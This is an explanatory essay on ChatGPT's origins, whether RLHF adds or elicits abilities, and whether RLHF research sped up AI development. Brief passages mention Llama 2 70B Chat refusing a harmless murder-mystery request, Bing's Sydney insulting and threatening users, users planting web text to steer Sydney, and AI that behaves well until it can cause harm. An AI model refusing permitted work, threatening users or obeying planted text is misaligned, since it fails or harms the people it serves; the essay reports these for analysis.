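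Timing alone can't explain why ChatGPT succeeded and Galactica failed, since both appeared in the same month. It could still have mattered, because the GPT-3.5 base model finished training only in early 2022, and a ChatGPT released in 2021 would have been weaker. Kahn mentions a more cynical theory, that OpenAI timed the launch to help it raise money, which the company denied. This might explain why OpenAI released a chatbot when it did, but not why so many people kept using it.

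The best evidence that open access helped ChatGPT spread may come from its own testers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that they had not taken to the chatbot as the company hoped because they weren't sure what to talk to it about. OpenAI turned for a while to specialist bots for professionals, but lacked suitable data, and then released ChatGPT almost as a last resort. Fedus and Schulman, however, remembered testers liking the product. If Brockman is right, a chat window and a fine-tuned model did not much excite a small group of testers. After the public release, people could see what others had thought of asking. Schulman remembered his Twitter feed filling with screenshots of ChatGPT's answers.

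### Was ChatGPT innovative?

In January 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a group of journalists and executives that ChatGPT's underlying techniques were not particularly innovative. He said it was "well put together", but that Google, Meta and half a dozen startups had very similar technology. According to ZDNet's *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'* (2023), he argued that Google had invented the transformer, that training by prediction was older than OpenAI, and that RLHF came from Google's DeepMind. He was only half right about RLHF, since the 2017 paper with the backflipping robot was joint work by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind.

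LeCun was right that the main ingredients were not new, and Fedus and Leike said much the same. His further claim that OpenAI was not ahead of other laboratories is harder to accept. When he was asked why Google and Meta had no such system, he said that both had a lot to lose by releasing programs that make things up. This explanation fits Google, which kept LaMDA behind a waiting list, but it fits Meta less well, because Meta had taken that risk twice in the previous six months.

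One reply to LeCun is that making a model usable is itself a technical result. Carpenter argues that packaging and user experience matter, but the improvements in LaMDA and InstructGPT required new data and further training. A chat window did not make LaMDA's base model helpful, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 on the same prompts, with no difference in interface. Leike also treated usability as progress. He told Heaven that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than its predecessors but was closer to what people want from a model, which he called "amazing progress".

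LeCun could accept all of this and still say that the methods were old. The two sides disagree mostly about whether "innovative" should describe a method or what someone achieves with it. Neither position implies that RLHF was the decisive step. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun says he was surprised by how well simple prediction works for text, which is a point about pretraining.

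### Why user numbers can't identify the training step

ChatGPT's dialogue training, chat window and free access all reached the public on the same day. OpenAI would have had to offer some people the GPT-3.5 base model on the same free page, with the same publicity, to find out how much the fine-tuning contributed to ChatGPT's popularity. It never did, and it didn't release a version with only supervised fine-tuning either.

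Text-davinci-003 is the closest example of a model with RLHF but without a free chat page. It didn't become widely known, so RLHF was not sufficient for mass adoption. But it came out only two days before ChatGPT, and OpenAI offered it to developers, not to the general public. It also lacked ChatGPT's dialogue training, so even with more time and a wider audience, comparing the two would have mixed the effect of the interface with that of the training data.

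The user numbers also depend on what OpenAI was willing to spend. Altman put the computing cost at a few cents per conversation, and OpenAI charged users nothing. Even a small charge might have kept many people from trying ChatGPT.

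## Did preference fine-tuning add abilities or bring out existing ones?

ChatGPT's developers described it as easier to use than earlier models, not more capable. Many researchers think fine-tuning in general has this effect. According to the elicitation view, a model acquires its abilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning selects the style and role in which they appear.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed the best-known version of the view that fine-tuning brings out existing abilities, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while alignment (here, fine-tuning a model to respond as people want) teaches it which formats to use with people. They reasoned that if alignment is mostly about style, a rather small set of examples should be enough, which others could test. *A Survey of Large Language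 Models* (2023) says it is widely recognized that supervised fine-tuning mainly unlocks abilities and does not add new ones.

Lambert accepts the elicitation view, that abilities come from pretraining, but rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a little fine-tuning is enough to bring them out. He compares a base model to a Formula 1 car at the start of a season, whose team keeps the chassis and engine but can still make the car much faster by working on everything else. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, he writes that people who think post-training is "just for vibes" are wrong, because it also changes how models behave, for instance by getting them to reason at length.

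### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI ran the most direct test on GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3.5. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base model with the RLHF model on the multiple-choice sections of exams designed for people. Both models had worked examples in the prompt. The base model averaged 73.7 percent and the RLHF model 74.0 percent.

This comparison is close to an ideal test of whether RLHF creates new abilities, since the base model had help from its prompt. RLHF barely changed the average exam score. Scores on individual exams moved in both directions, so gains in some subjects could have offset losses in others.

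OpenAI left out the written-answer questions because its method of collecting the answers favoured models that follow instructions. The comparison therefore covers only abilities that multiple-choice questions can test.

The same report gives a very different result on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. The GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and RLHF then improved it greatly. The elicitation view can explain this, because a base model predicts what people would write, and people often write the misconception. The model may have been able to give the correct answer all along, with RLHF making it the usual one. On exam topics, what people commonly write is more often true, so RLHF had less to correct.

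### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues tested their hypothesis by fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens, with no reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and drew the last 50 from a public collection of language tasks. They wanted varied requests with answers in a consistent style.

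Crowdworkers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA's answer or rated the two equal in 65 percent of comparisons with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The same figure was 58 percent against Google's Bard, 46 percent against Anthropic's Claude and 43 percent against GPT-4.

These results show that supervised fine-tuning on a small dataset can produce a good assistant. They don't show how much RLHF would have added, because none of the four rivals shares LIMA's base model. The only other model in the comparison that does is a LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset, and people preferred LIMA's answers. In further tests on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, better answers and more varied questions improved the results, but more examples of the same kind did not. Ouyang and colleagues had found something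 similar when they fine-tuned GPT-3 on large public collections.

LIMA could hold a conversation although none of its 1,000 fine-tuning examples was a dialogue, and adding 30 dialogues greatly improved its conversations. Thirty dialogues are far too few to teach a model conversation from nothing, but they are enough to show it which of the many kinds of text in its pretraining data to produce.

### A prompt instead of training

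In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured, token by token, how fine-tuning changes a model's output. They had a fine-tuned model, Llama 2 7B Chat, answer a question by always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the token the fine-tuned model had chosen.

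Across 1,000 questions, the token the fine-tuned model chose was also the base model's first choice 77.7 percent of the time and among its top three 92.2 percent of the time. The tokens that the base model ranked lower mostly concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". Tokens that carried facts mostly ranked first. The two models differed most at the start of an answer.

These percentages make the models look more alike than they are in use, because the base model was always continuing the fine-tuned model's text. Suppose that 8 tokens in a 100-token answer each have a probability of 5 percent under the base model, and that the other 92 are certain. The base model would write that answer about once in 26 billion attempts. It might give the same information in other words, or it might produce more questions, as GPT-3 did with the moon landing prompt. The token counts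 are good evidence that the facts in an answer come from pretraining, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning changes little.

Lin and colleagues then tried replacing fine-tuning with a prompt called URIAL. It contains general instructions and three example answers, 1,011 tokens in all, and stays the same for every question. OpenAI's models scored the answers to 1,000 requests on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy and safety, using a scale from 1 to 5.

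| Base model | Simple template, no examples | URIAL prompt | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 (supervised) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

With the two stronger base models, the URIAL prompt did better than the companies' own fine-tuning. It also avoided some faults of fine-tuning, such as Llama 2 70B Chat's refusal to suggest a twist for a murder mystery. But the models in the table were all weak at coding and mathematics compared with OpenAI's, and Lin and colleagues write that such tasks may still need fine-tuning.

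The prompt also drew on models trained with RLHF. The researchers adapted its instructions from those for Llama 2 Chat and wrote the example answers in the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a summary. URIAL shows that a short prompt can turn a base model into a good assistant, but not that anyone would have written that prompt before seeing a fine-tuned assistant.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) estimates how much of fine-tuning's effect is restyling. The researchers isolated the part of a fine-tuned model's changes that only restyles its tokens, added that part alone to the base model, and compared the result with the fully tuned model. Restyling accounted for a significant portion of the improvement, but not all of it, and its share was especially large in safety and in avoiding toxic language.

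### Copying ChatGPT's style

If fine-tuning supplied a large part of a model's abilities, then fine-tuning a weaker base model on ChatGPT's answers should transfer many of them. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GPT-2 and on LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using up to 150 million tokens of data, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

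The copies seemed excellent at first, with crowdworkers rating about 70 percent of the best one's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's style had transferred almost completely. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13 percent of the time, the copy did so 81 percent of the time, and ChatGPT itself did so 83 percent of the time when it answered again.

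The knowledge had not transferred. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the copies did worse than the base models they came from.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Natural Questions score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | none | 17 |
| LLaMA 7B | ChatGPT conversations | 10 |
| LLaMA 7B | ChatGPT's factual questions and answers | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | none | 20 |
| LLaMA 13B | ChatGPT conversations | 15 |
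| LLaMA 13B | ChatGPT's factual questions and answers | 27 |
| ChatGPT | – | 31 |

Fine-tuning on more conversations did not improve results on any of the benchmarks, which also covered exams and programming, but using a larger base model did. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly trains a model to use knowledge it already has, a view they credit to Schulman. He had also warned that training a model to give answers it has no basis for teaches it to guess.

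The 13-billion-parameter model gained 7 points after training on about 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of the test. These examples can't have contained the answers to most test questions, so the model had probably become better at stating facts it had already learned. But the study tested only imitation, and the researchers note that reinforcement learning with ChatGPT's help might have worked better.

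*Physics of Language Models* (2026) extends the point from facts to skills. It cites an earlier experiment in which a model pretrained only on error-free mathematics solutions did not learn to correct mistakes, and post-training came too late to teach this skill. Fine-tuning the whole model worked only when it ran for about as long as pretraining, which the paper calls "effectively continued pretraining". So later training can add a skill if it runs long enough, but InstructGPT's fine-tuning was far shorter.

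### Where more examples keep helping

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested whether a small set of examples is enough. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or multi-step questions. In every case, accuracy kept rising with the number of examples D, roughly in proportion to D^(1/b), where b is a constant for each model and task. If b were 4, sixteen times as many examples would double the accuracy.

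About 100 examples were enough to fix most formatting errors, such as not breaking a problem into sub-questions. Reasoning and arithmetic errors continued to fall with more examples.

Their clearest result is about how to measure success. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school math problems from GSM8K, then had GPT-4o choose between the two copies' answers.

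| | LIMA's examples | Mathematics examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| How often GPT-4o preferred the answer | 84.4% | 0.24% |

The judge nearly always preferred the copy that was usually wrong, evidently because that copy wrote like a chatbot. LIMA's original results and URIAL's scores come from similar judgements by people or models, so they are weak evidence about mathematical ability.

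In another experiment, the researchers gave Llama 3 8B facts from after its training data ended and asked questions that needed a further step. For instance, the model might be told which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify and asked to name that artist's father. With the relevant fact in its prompt, the base model answered 34 percent of the questions correctly. A copy trained to answer multi-step questions about older facts got 71 percent. But a copy trained only on LIMA's general examples got 48 percent, so a good part of the improvement came from learning to answer questions at all.

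These results refute the claim that a few examples are enough for every task. They are weaker evidence against the claim that abilities come from pretraining. Models with better base versions stayed ahead at every amount of fine-tuning, and a skill that a base model uses unreliably could also take thousands of examples to bring out fully. The study covered only supervised fine-tuning, so it can't establish what RLHF does.

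### Unfamiliar inputs

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained models on one kind of input and tested them on others, for example training them to summarize Reddit posts and then testing them on news articles. RLHF generalized better than supervised fine-tuning, and its advantage grew as the test inputs became less like the training data.

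This counts against the view that preference training teaches only a house style, because a style learned from one kind of text would not obviously help with another. It is still compatible with elicitation, since both methods started from the same base model and RLHF may have brought out that model's abilities on a wider range of inputs.

Later work traces part of the difference to the training data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) examines decision-making tasks on which models had seemed to memorize during supervised fine-tuning, and finds that much of the memorizing came from using the same instruction throughout training. When the examples included varied instructions and worked-out reasoning, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves, in a simplified mathematical model, that supervised fine-tuning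 carries over to a new mixture of problems if the solution methods those problems need were common enough in the training examples. Reinforcement learning has an advantage when the examples are narrow because it can explore methods they rarely show.

Many of InstructGPT's written examples reused the same instructions, so RLHF's advantage over supervised fine-tuning in 2022 may have depended partly on how narrow those examples were.

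### What fine-tuning took away

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it considers 80 percent likely to be right are right 80 percent of the time. A common measure is the expected calibration error, which is calculated by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy. On a sample of MMLU exam questions, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives an error of 0.007 (0.7 percentage points) for the base model and 0.074 (7.4 points) after post-training.

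Pretraining favors good calibration. Suppose a certain kind of sentence continues with "yes" 70 percent of the time and "no" 30 percent. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 70 percent has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives it 99 percent has an average loss of 1.39. Reinforcement learning does not favor calibration in this way. If "yes" earns more reward on average, the model does best by always answering "yes".

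A fine-tuned model can be less well calibrated than its base model but better calibrated than an earlier model. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was right on 93 percent of the answers to which it gave an average probability of 0.96. GPT-3.5 was right on only 55 percent of the answers it gave with similar confidence.

RLHF does not always make calibration worse than it was after supervised fine-tuning. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compared models' stated confidence before and after PPO. When Llama 3 8B answered directly, PPO reduced its calibration error on common-sense questions from 0.21 to 0.17 but raised it on GSM8K from 0.86 to 0.88. For Mistral 7B, the error rose slightly on all three tests. A modified version of PPO cut Llama's error on the common-sense questions to 0.05. Much of the overconfidence therefore comes from the way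 the reward works, and developers can correct it.

Fine-tuned models also give less varied answers. ChatGPT became known for repeating the same few jokes. Kirk and colleagues found that, by several measures, RLHF produced substantially less varied outputs than supervised fine-tuning.

The formula for the ideal result of RLHF shows how this can happen. Suppose a model is equally likely to tell either of two jokes, and the reward model scores the first 0.1 higher than the second. That gap means people should prefer the first joke only 52.5 percent of the time. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the ideal result multiplies the odds of the first joke by e^(0.1/0.02), or about 148, so the model tells it 99.3 percent of the time. Real training moves in the same direction but stops short of this.

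Other parts of the process also contribute to the loss of variety. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* finds that supervised and reward-based training affect variety differently, depending on whether one measures the model's choice of the next token or its finished answers. *The Price of Format* (2025) traces some of the loss to the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's.

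Some of the lost variety can be recovered. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) added a novelty bonus to the reward, which raised the variety of summaries by 18 percent for a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and by 14 percent for a 3-billion-parameter one, compared with ordinary PPO. It may not all be worth recovering, though. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counted only answers that met a quality standard, and found that preference-tuned models produced more variety in meaning than base models did, because more of their answers met the standard.

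One would expect both losses if RLHF mostly makes some of a base model's possible answers much more likely and the rest much less likely. But they don't rule out that RLHF also taught the model something new.

### A prompt that nobody would find

Suppose a base model solves a certain kind of problem only after one particular string of 20 tokens, which is meaningless to people. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 strings of that length, so nobody will find the right one by trial and error. Suppose fine-tuning then makes the model solve these problems whenever someone asks.

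Whether bringing out an ability differs from adding it depends on why one is asking. For a user, fine-tuning added an ability, because there was no practical way to get the solutions before. But someone asking where the ability came from would credit pretraining with nearly all of it, because twenty tokens carry about 40 bytes of information, which is too little to hold a method for solving the problems.

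A very long prompt may be easy to find, but it may not show that a model already had an ability. If a model solves problems only after reading a textbook chapter in the prompt, it may have learned the method from the chapter. A prompt that includes the answers would make almost any model look able.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes the hypothesis measurable. It defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. If the program may call a pretrained model, any prompt or change to the weights counts towards its length. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that access to a pretrained model greatly shortens the program needed for many tasks. In reply to Raghavendra and colleagues and to Lambert, the paper argues that needing thousands of fine-tuning examples doesn't refute this version.

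Programs that reached high scores could take megabytes or gigabytes with only a base model, but after post-training, less than a kilobyte was enough for the same scores. By this measure, post-training made the abilities far easier to reach. But length is a poor guide to how hard a program is to find, as the 20-token string shows, and nobody can prove that a given program is the shortest.

A practical test would limit both the length of the prompt and the effort spent finding it. Researchers would split a task's problems, all with checkable answers, into a practice set and a test set. They would then use the practice set to find the best prompt for the base model, with a limit of, say, 1,000 tokens and a week of experiments. The prompt would have to be the same for every problem and contain no answers from the test set. If the prompted base model matched the fine-tuned model on the test set,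 fine-tuning would count as having brought out an existing ability. Otherwise, it would count as having added the ability, relative to those limits.

By this standard, fine-tuning elicited most of what makes Llama 2 70B a pleasant assistant, since a 1,011-token prompt had the same effect on the base model. GPT-4's multiple-choice exam results also meet the standard, with a prompt of worked examples. The result for InstructGPT is mixed, because a prompt found in an hour of searching closed only about half of the gap in people's preferences between the base and fine-tuned models.

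The test can miss an ability the base model has, because a better prompt might turn up after the budget runs out. Worked examples may also teach a method as well as bring out one the model already knows, so a success doesn't prove that the base model had the whole ability. The choice of budget is also arbitrary.

Running the test separately for each ability and each base model would at least avoid a false generalization. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that we can't tell from a method's name whether it added an ability, because both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning might extend what a model could already do or only reweight it. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) adds that the answer depends on the state of the base model. It cites an experiment in which a base model had the separate skills for a task but had never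 combined them, and reinforcement learning taught it combinations that carried over to new problems. One could describe that as bringing out old skills or as adding a new one.

Gains in reliability make it even harder to distinguish adding an ability from bringing out an existing one. If a base model gets each step of a task right 90 percent of the time and fine-tuning raises this to 99 percent, fine-tuning has only made an existing skill more reliable. But on a 50-step task that fails if any step is wrong, the base model succeeds about 0.5 percent of the time and the fine-tuned model about 60 percent.

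## Did research on RLHF speed up AI development?

Many of the people who developed RLHF were working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Some of them feared that people could lose control of very capable AI, and wanted more time to prepare. If their method made ChatGPT possible, they may have sped up a commercial race and reduced that time. This argument is weaker if ChatGPT owed more to its base model and free chat interface than to RLHF.

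Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper with the backflipping robot, worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and led alignment research there, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, he defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). He then argued at length in the comments, mainly with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong.

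### Why Christiano worked on RLHF

Since 2015, Christiano had thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it to take the actions they judged best. He expected simple versions to have problems, because consequences are hard to judge and an AI might behave well only until it could do serious harm. He was more interested in possible improvements. In one, iterated amplification, a person works on a hard problem with the help of several copies of an AI. The AI then learns from the result.

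Such methods need a model that can learn from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought this was impractical, so he tried to show that it worked. He considered starting with simulated feedback, but his manager Dario Amodei, who later cofounded Anthropic, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, before the release of InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

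Christiano argues that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until someone has built the basic solution and seen how it fails. He also thinks RLHF gave them practice with the ingredients of more ambitious methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. But he concedes that most of the follow-up research worked poorly on GPT-3. He had expected it to become interesting with a mid-sized GPT-3 model, and his estimate of the model size was off by a factor of about 100. Alignment researchers could therefore have worked on something else and waited for others to develop RLHF. He calls this the most compelling argument against RLHF research having had much impact.

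### His case that the speed-up was small

In early 2023, Christiano thought RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line", because imitation worked nearly as well and cruder techniques could fix many obvious faults. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but thought companies would then have had more reason to develop it themselves. He also thought safety researchers couldn't account for much of the field's progress, because there were too few of them and they focused too little on speeding it up.

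His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, bringing powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days.

Christiano also argued that holding back could do harm by creating an overhang, unused potential that someone later releases all at once. Without RLHF, people would underestimate what models could do, and progress would be slower at first but more abrupt once they found out.

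One commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF did no good if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters, and that one has to weigh any harm against the benefits. This is a fair answer, but timing matters for the commercial race too, so it helps his case only if the early years of RLHF were worth more to alignment than to business. That is plausible for 2017 to 2020, when the method earned almost nothing, although the poor results of the follow-up research make the benefit smaller.

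### The ten-billion-dollar reply

Habryka thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, by raising OpenAI's value and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited most of this to RLHF, which he called approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

He was wrong about that, because ChatGPT also had a new base model, as Christiano pointed out. But his argument doesn't depend on that claim, because a better base model would not have started a race if no company had been willing to release it. Habryka thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots had been that they said controversial things, and that preventing this would have been much harder with supervised examples alone. Another commenter guessed that RLHF and supervised fine-tuning differ only modestly in how well they produce good answers, but more in how well they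 prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely based on the bad ones.

Christiano attributed ChatGPT's impact mainly to its training as a conversational assistant, its ease of access, and the public's lack of awareness of how far language models had come. He thought people would have discovered that progress anyway, probably by the time GPT-4 came out.

Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing after comparing definitions. Habryka counted all spending on AI in 2023, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano was "probably happy to agree" with that. They then estimated how much sooner artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work, would arrive as a result.

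| Cause of the speed-up | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| RLHF research | a few days | at least 4–8 weeks |

The bottom row is less exact than the top one. Christiano's estimate of a few days covers only his own work, and Habryka's figure follows from his view that RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Habryka's estimates are higher mainly because he thought the new money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending, so he gave it three to five times the weight. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much more intense.

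### Would imitation have been enough?

Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good dialogues. Habryka thought otherwise and suspected this was the crux of their disagreement.

OpenAI's experiments somewhat support Habryka's view. Contractors clearly preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that imitation works "nearly as well". But a worse model can still be good enough for a popular product. LIMA, trained without RLHF, was later competitive with text-davinci-003, though it used a different base model and was tested mostly on ordinary requests rather than hostile ones.

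Christiano also cited the modest difference that RLHF seemed to make between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because text-davinci-002 may have been trained to imitate RLHF models, which would make it better than a supervised model would have been if nobody had worked on RLHF.

Habryka thought he had found a natural experiment in February 2023, when Microsoft put a chatbot known as Sydney into its search engine, Bing. Sydney insulted and threatened some users. Habryka argued that RLHF made the difference between a viable and an unviable product, relying on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without it. A commenter replied that Microsoft had probably done the supervised training badly. Sydney repeated itself a great deal, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, which were trained without RLHF, did not. Sydney also read web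 pages, and users planted text on them to steer it.

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, agrees with Habryka in *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026). He also cites people's preference for the smallest InstructGPT over the largest GPT-3. Ngo believes the larger model had supervised fine-tuning, but it had none, so the comparison shows the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, not what RLHF added.

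### Would someone else have developed it?

Christiano expected that without his help, John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would still have used RLHF or something equally good. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had published PPO in 2017, and Christiano thought the success of GPT-3 would have drawn Schulman to language models anyway.

Habryka did not accept Schulman as an independent case, because Schulman cared about safety too and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would help commercialize AI. Christiano doubted that Schulman would have stayed away, since Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka said he would be more impressed by RLHF teams at organizations without ties to Christiano.

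The systems that companies and researchers described or released in the 15 months before ChatGPT make a rough test:

| Date | System | RLHF | Ties to OpenAI's early RLHF team |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | FLAN (Google) | no | – |
| October 2021 | T0 (BigScience) | no | – |
| January 2022 | LaMDA (Google) | no | – |
| March 2022 | InstructGPT (OpenAI) | yes | same company |
| April 2022 | Anthropic's assistant | yes | former OpenAI staff |
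| by mid-2022 | text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | no | same company |
| August 2022 | BlenderBot 3 (Meta) | no | – |
| September 2022 | Sparrow (DeepMind) | yes | Irving |

Instruction tuning without reinforcement learning was therefore well established, and at least two large companies had built chatbots without RLHF. But every system in the table that did use RLHF came from people with ties to OpenAI's early work. Geoffrey Irving had led OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models before he moved to DeepMind and led the work on Sparrow. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had expected RLHF to fail because "just using RL seemed too easy", according to a remark quoted by Ngo. He later concluded that a real chatbot needed RLHF. DeepMind had many reinforcement learning experts, so his doubts count against the idea that any laboratory with such expertise would soon have tried RLHF.

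Ngo objects to the argument that someone else would have done the work. He writes that the people most likely to have done it were also safety researchers, who justified their own work in the same way. He gives WebGPT, ChatGPT's direct predecessor, as an example. Schulman presented it partly as alignment work, arguing that a model that can look things up will be more honest, and several researchers joined the project for that reason.

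Without those people, companies seem more likely to have adopted a substitute for RLHF than RLHF itself. Google had already trained LaMDA to rate its own candidate replies. Christiano thought that if companies had not adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would have been that cruder methods worked just as well. Competition would have pushed them to look for such methods. *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) argues that pressure to release new models creates strong incentives to build better alignment tools.

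Incentives don't guarantee speed, though. TeamDay's *John Schulman* reports Schulman as saying that, with full hindsight, a few people could have reached GPT-3.5's level in 2018 or 2019. If he is right, the field took three or four years longer than it had to, so one can't assume that somebody will promptly take every available step.

### How long a delay is plausible?

If nobody had worked on RLHF before 2022, OpenAI would still have had the GPT-3.5 base model early that year and could have used supervised fine-tuning to turn it into an assistant by the summer. If the public had found that assistant good enough, the delay would have been close to zero. If OpenAI had been forced to withdraw it because of bad answers, as Meta withdrew Galactica, the next opportunity would have been GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT.

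The delay would have been longer only if RLHF was both necessary and slow to reinvent. OpenAI took about two and a half years to get from its first RLHF results with language models to InstructGPT. A team starting in 2022 would have had better models and a stronger commercial motive, so a year or two seems a reasonable upper estimate of the chatbot's delay.

AI as a whole would have lost much less time than that, because companies would have gone on buying chips and training base models. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before it released ChatGPT. The main loss would have been the investment that ChatGPT attracted. If progress were proportional to spending, 2 to 5 percent less money for one year would delay it by 7 to 18 days. Christiano estimated the effect of a one-year change at less than a week, and noted that the answer depends on diminishing returns and on how much investment leads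 to further investment.

The answer depends most on how much ChatGPT sped up the growth of AI investment. Ngo cites a figure that AI investment made up 39 percent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. If ChatGPT started that boom a year early, it affected far more than 2 to 5 percent of one year's spending, and even Habryka's estimate of 16 weeks could be too low. If GPT-4 would have started the same boom a few months later, Christiano's range looks about right. A few weeks seems the best guess for how much RLHF research sped up AI development, but zero and several months are both easy to defend.

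### A larger effect through scaling

RLHF may also have sped up AI development by giving researchers a reason to build larger models. Ngo quotes two recent histories of the field on this. In *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao reports that Amodei told her in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a language model strong enough for people to give it feedback and discuss human values with it. In Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, Irving recalls that the team struggled to get models to obey instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger". Amodei went on to lead the scaling of GPT-3.

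According to Mallaby, Amodei, Irving and Christiano favoured aggressive scaling, which he calls the starting gun in a destabilizing race. Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, the episode Mallaby had in mind. But in 2023 Christiano had already said that the big argument for a negative impact was the part safety-minded people played in training language models, not RLHF. He also pointed out that neither the transformer nor generative pretraining, which Alec Radford introduced at OpenAI, came out of alignment research.

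If RLHF research sped up AI development mainly by encouraging more pretraining, it would have done so even if RLHF had added nothing to ChatGPT.

### Retrospectives from 2025 and 2026

Ngo thinks nobody can reliably work out how history would otherwise have gone, so he doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He complains that safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic could always find a reason why their own contribution to progress was harmless. He especially criticizes the overhang argument, which people used to defend faster progress in algorithms, investment and public awareness. Each time, they assumed that something else would limit the pace later, but little is left to limit it if safety researchers speed up everything.

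In a comment on *What just happened?*, Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on how people can supervise very capable AI, agreed that the overhang arguments looked bad or half-baked in retrospect, but thought Christiano's other reasons had mostly held up. He thought RLHF was the right thing to build first because without it researchers couldn't have told whether a more complex method such as debate added anything. He also thought alignment progress would almost inevitably help sell AI, since many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. He therefore considered the fact that a piece of research sped up AI "far from decisive" in judging the research.

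Ngo also softened his view after a commenter pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic alignment researchers, had praised OpenAI's summarization work for measuring how optimizing too hard against a reward model backfires. Ngo wrote that this moved him a bit from thinking the work had gone wrong predictably towards thinking it had been a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

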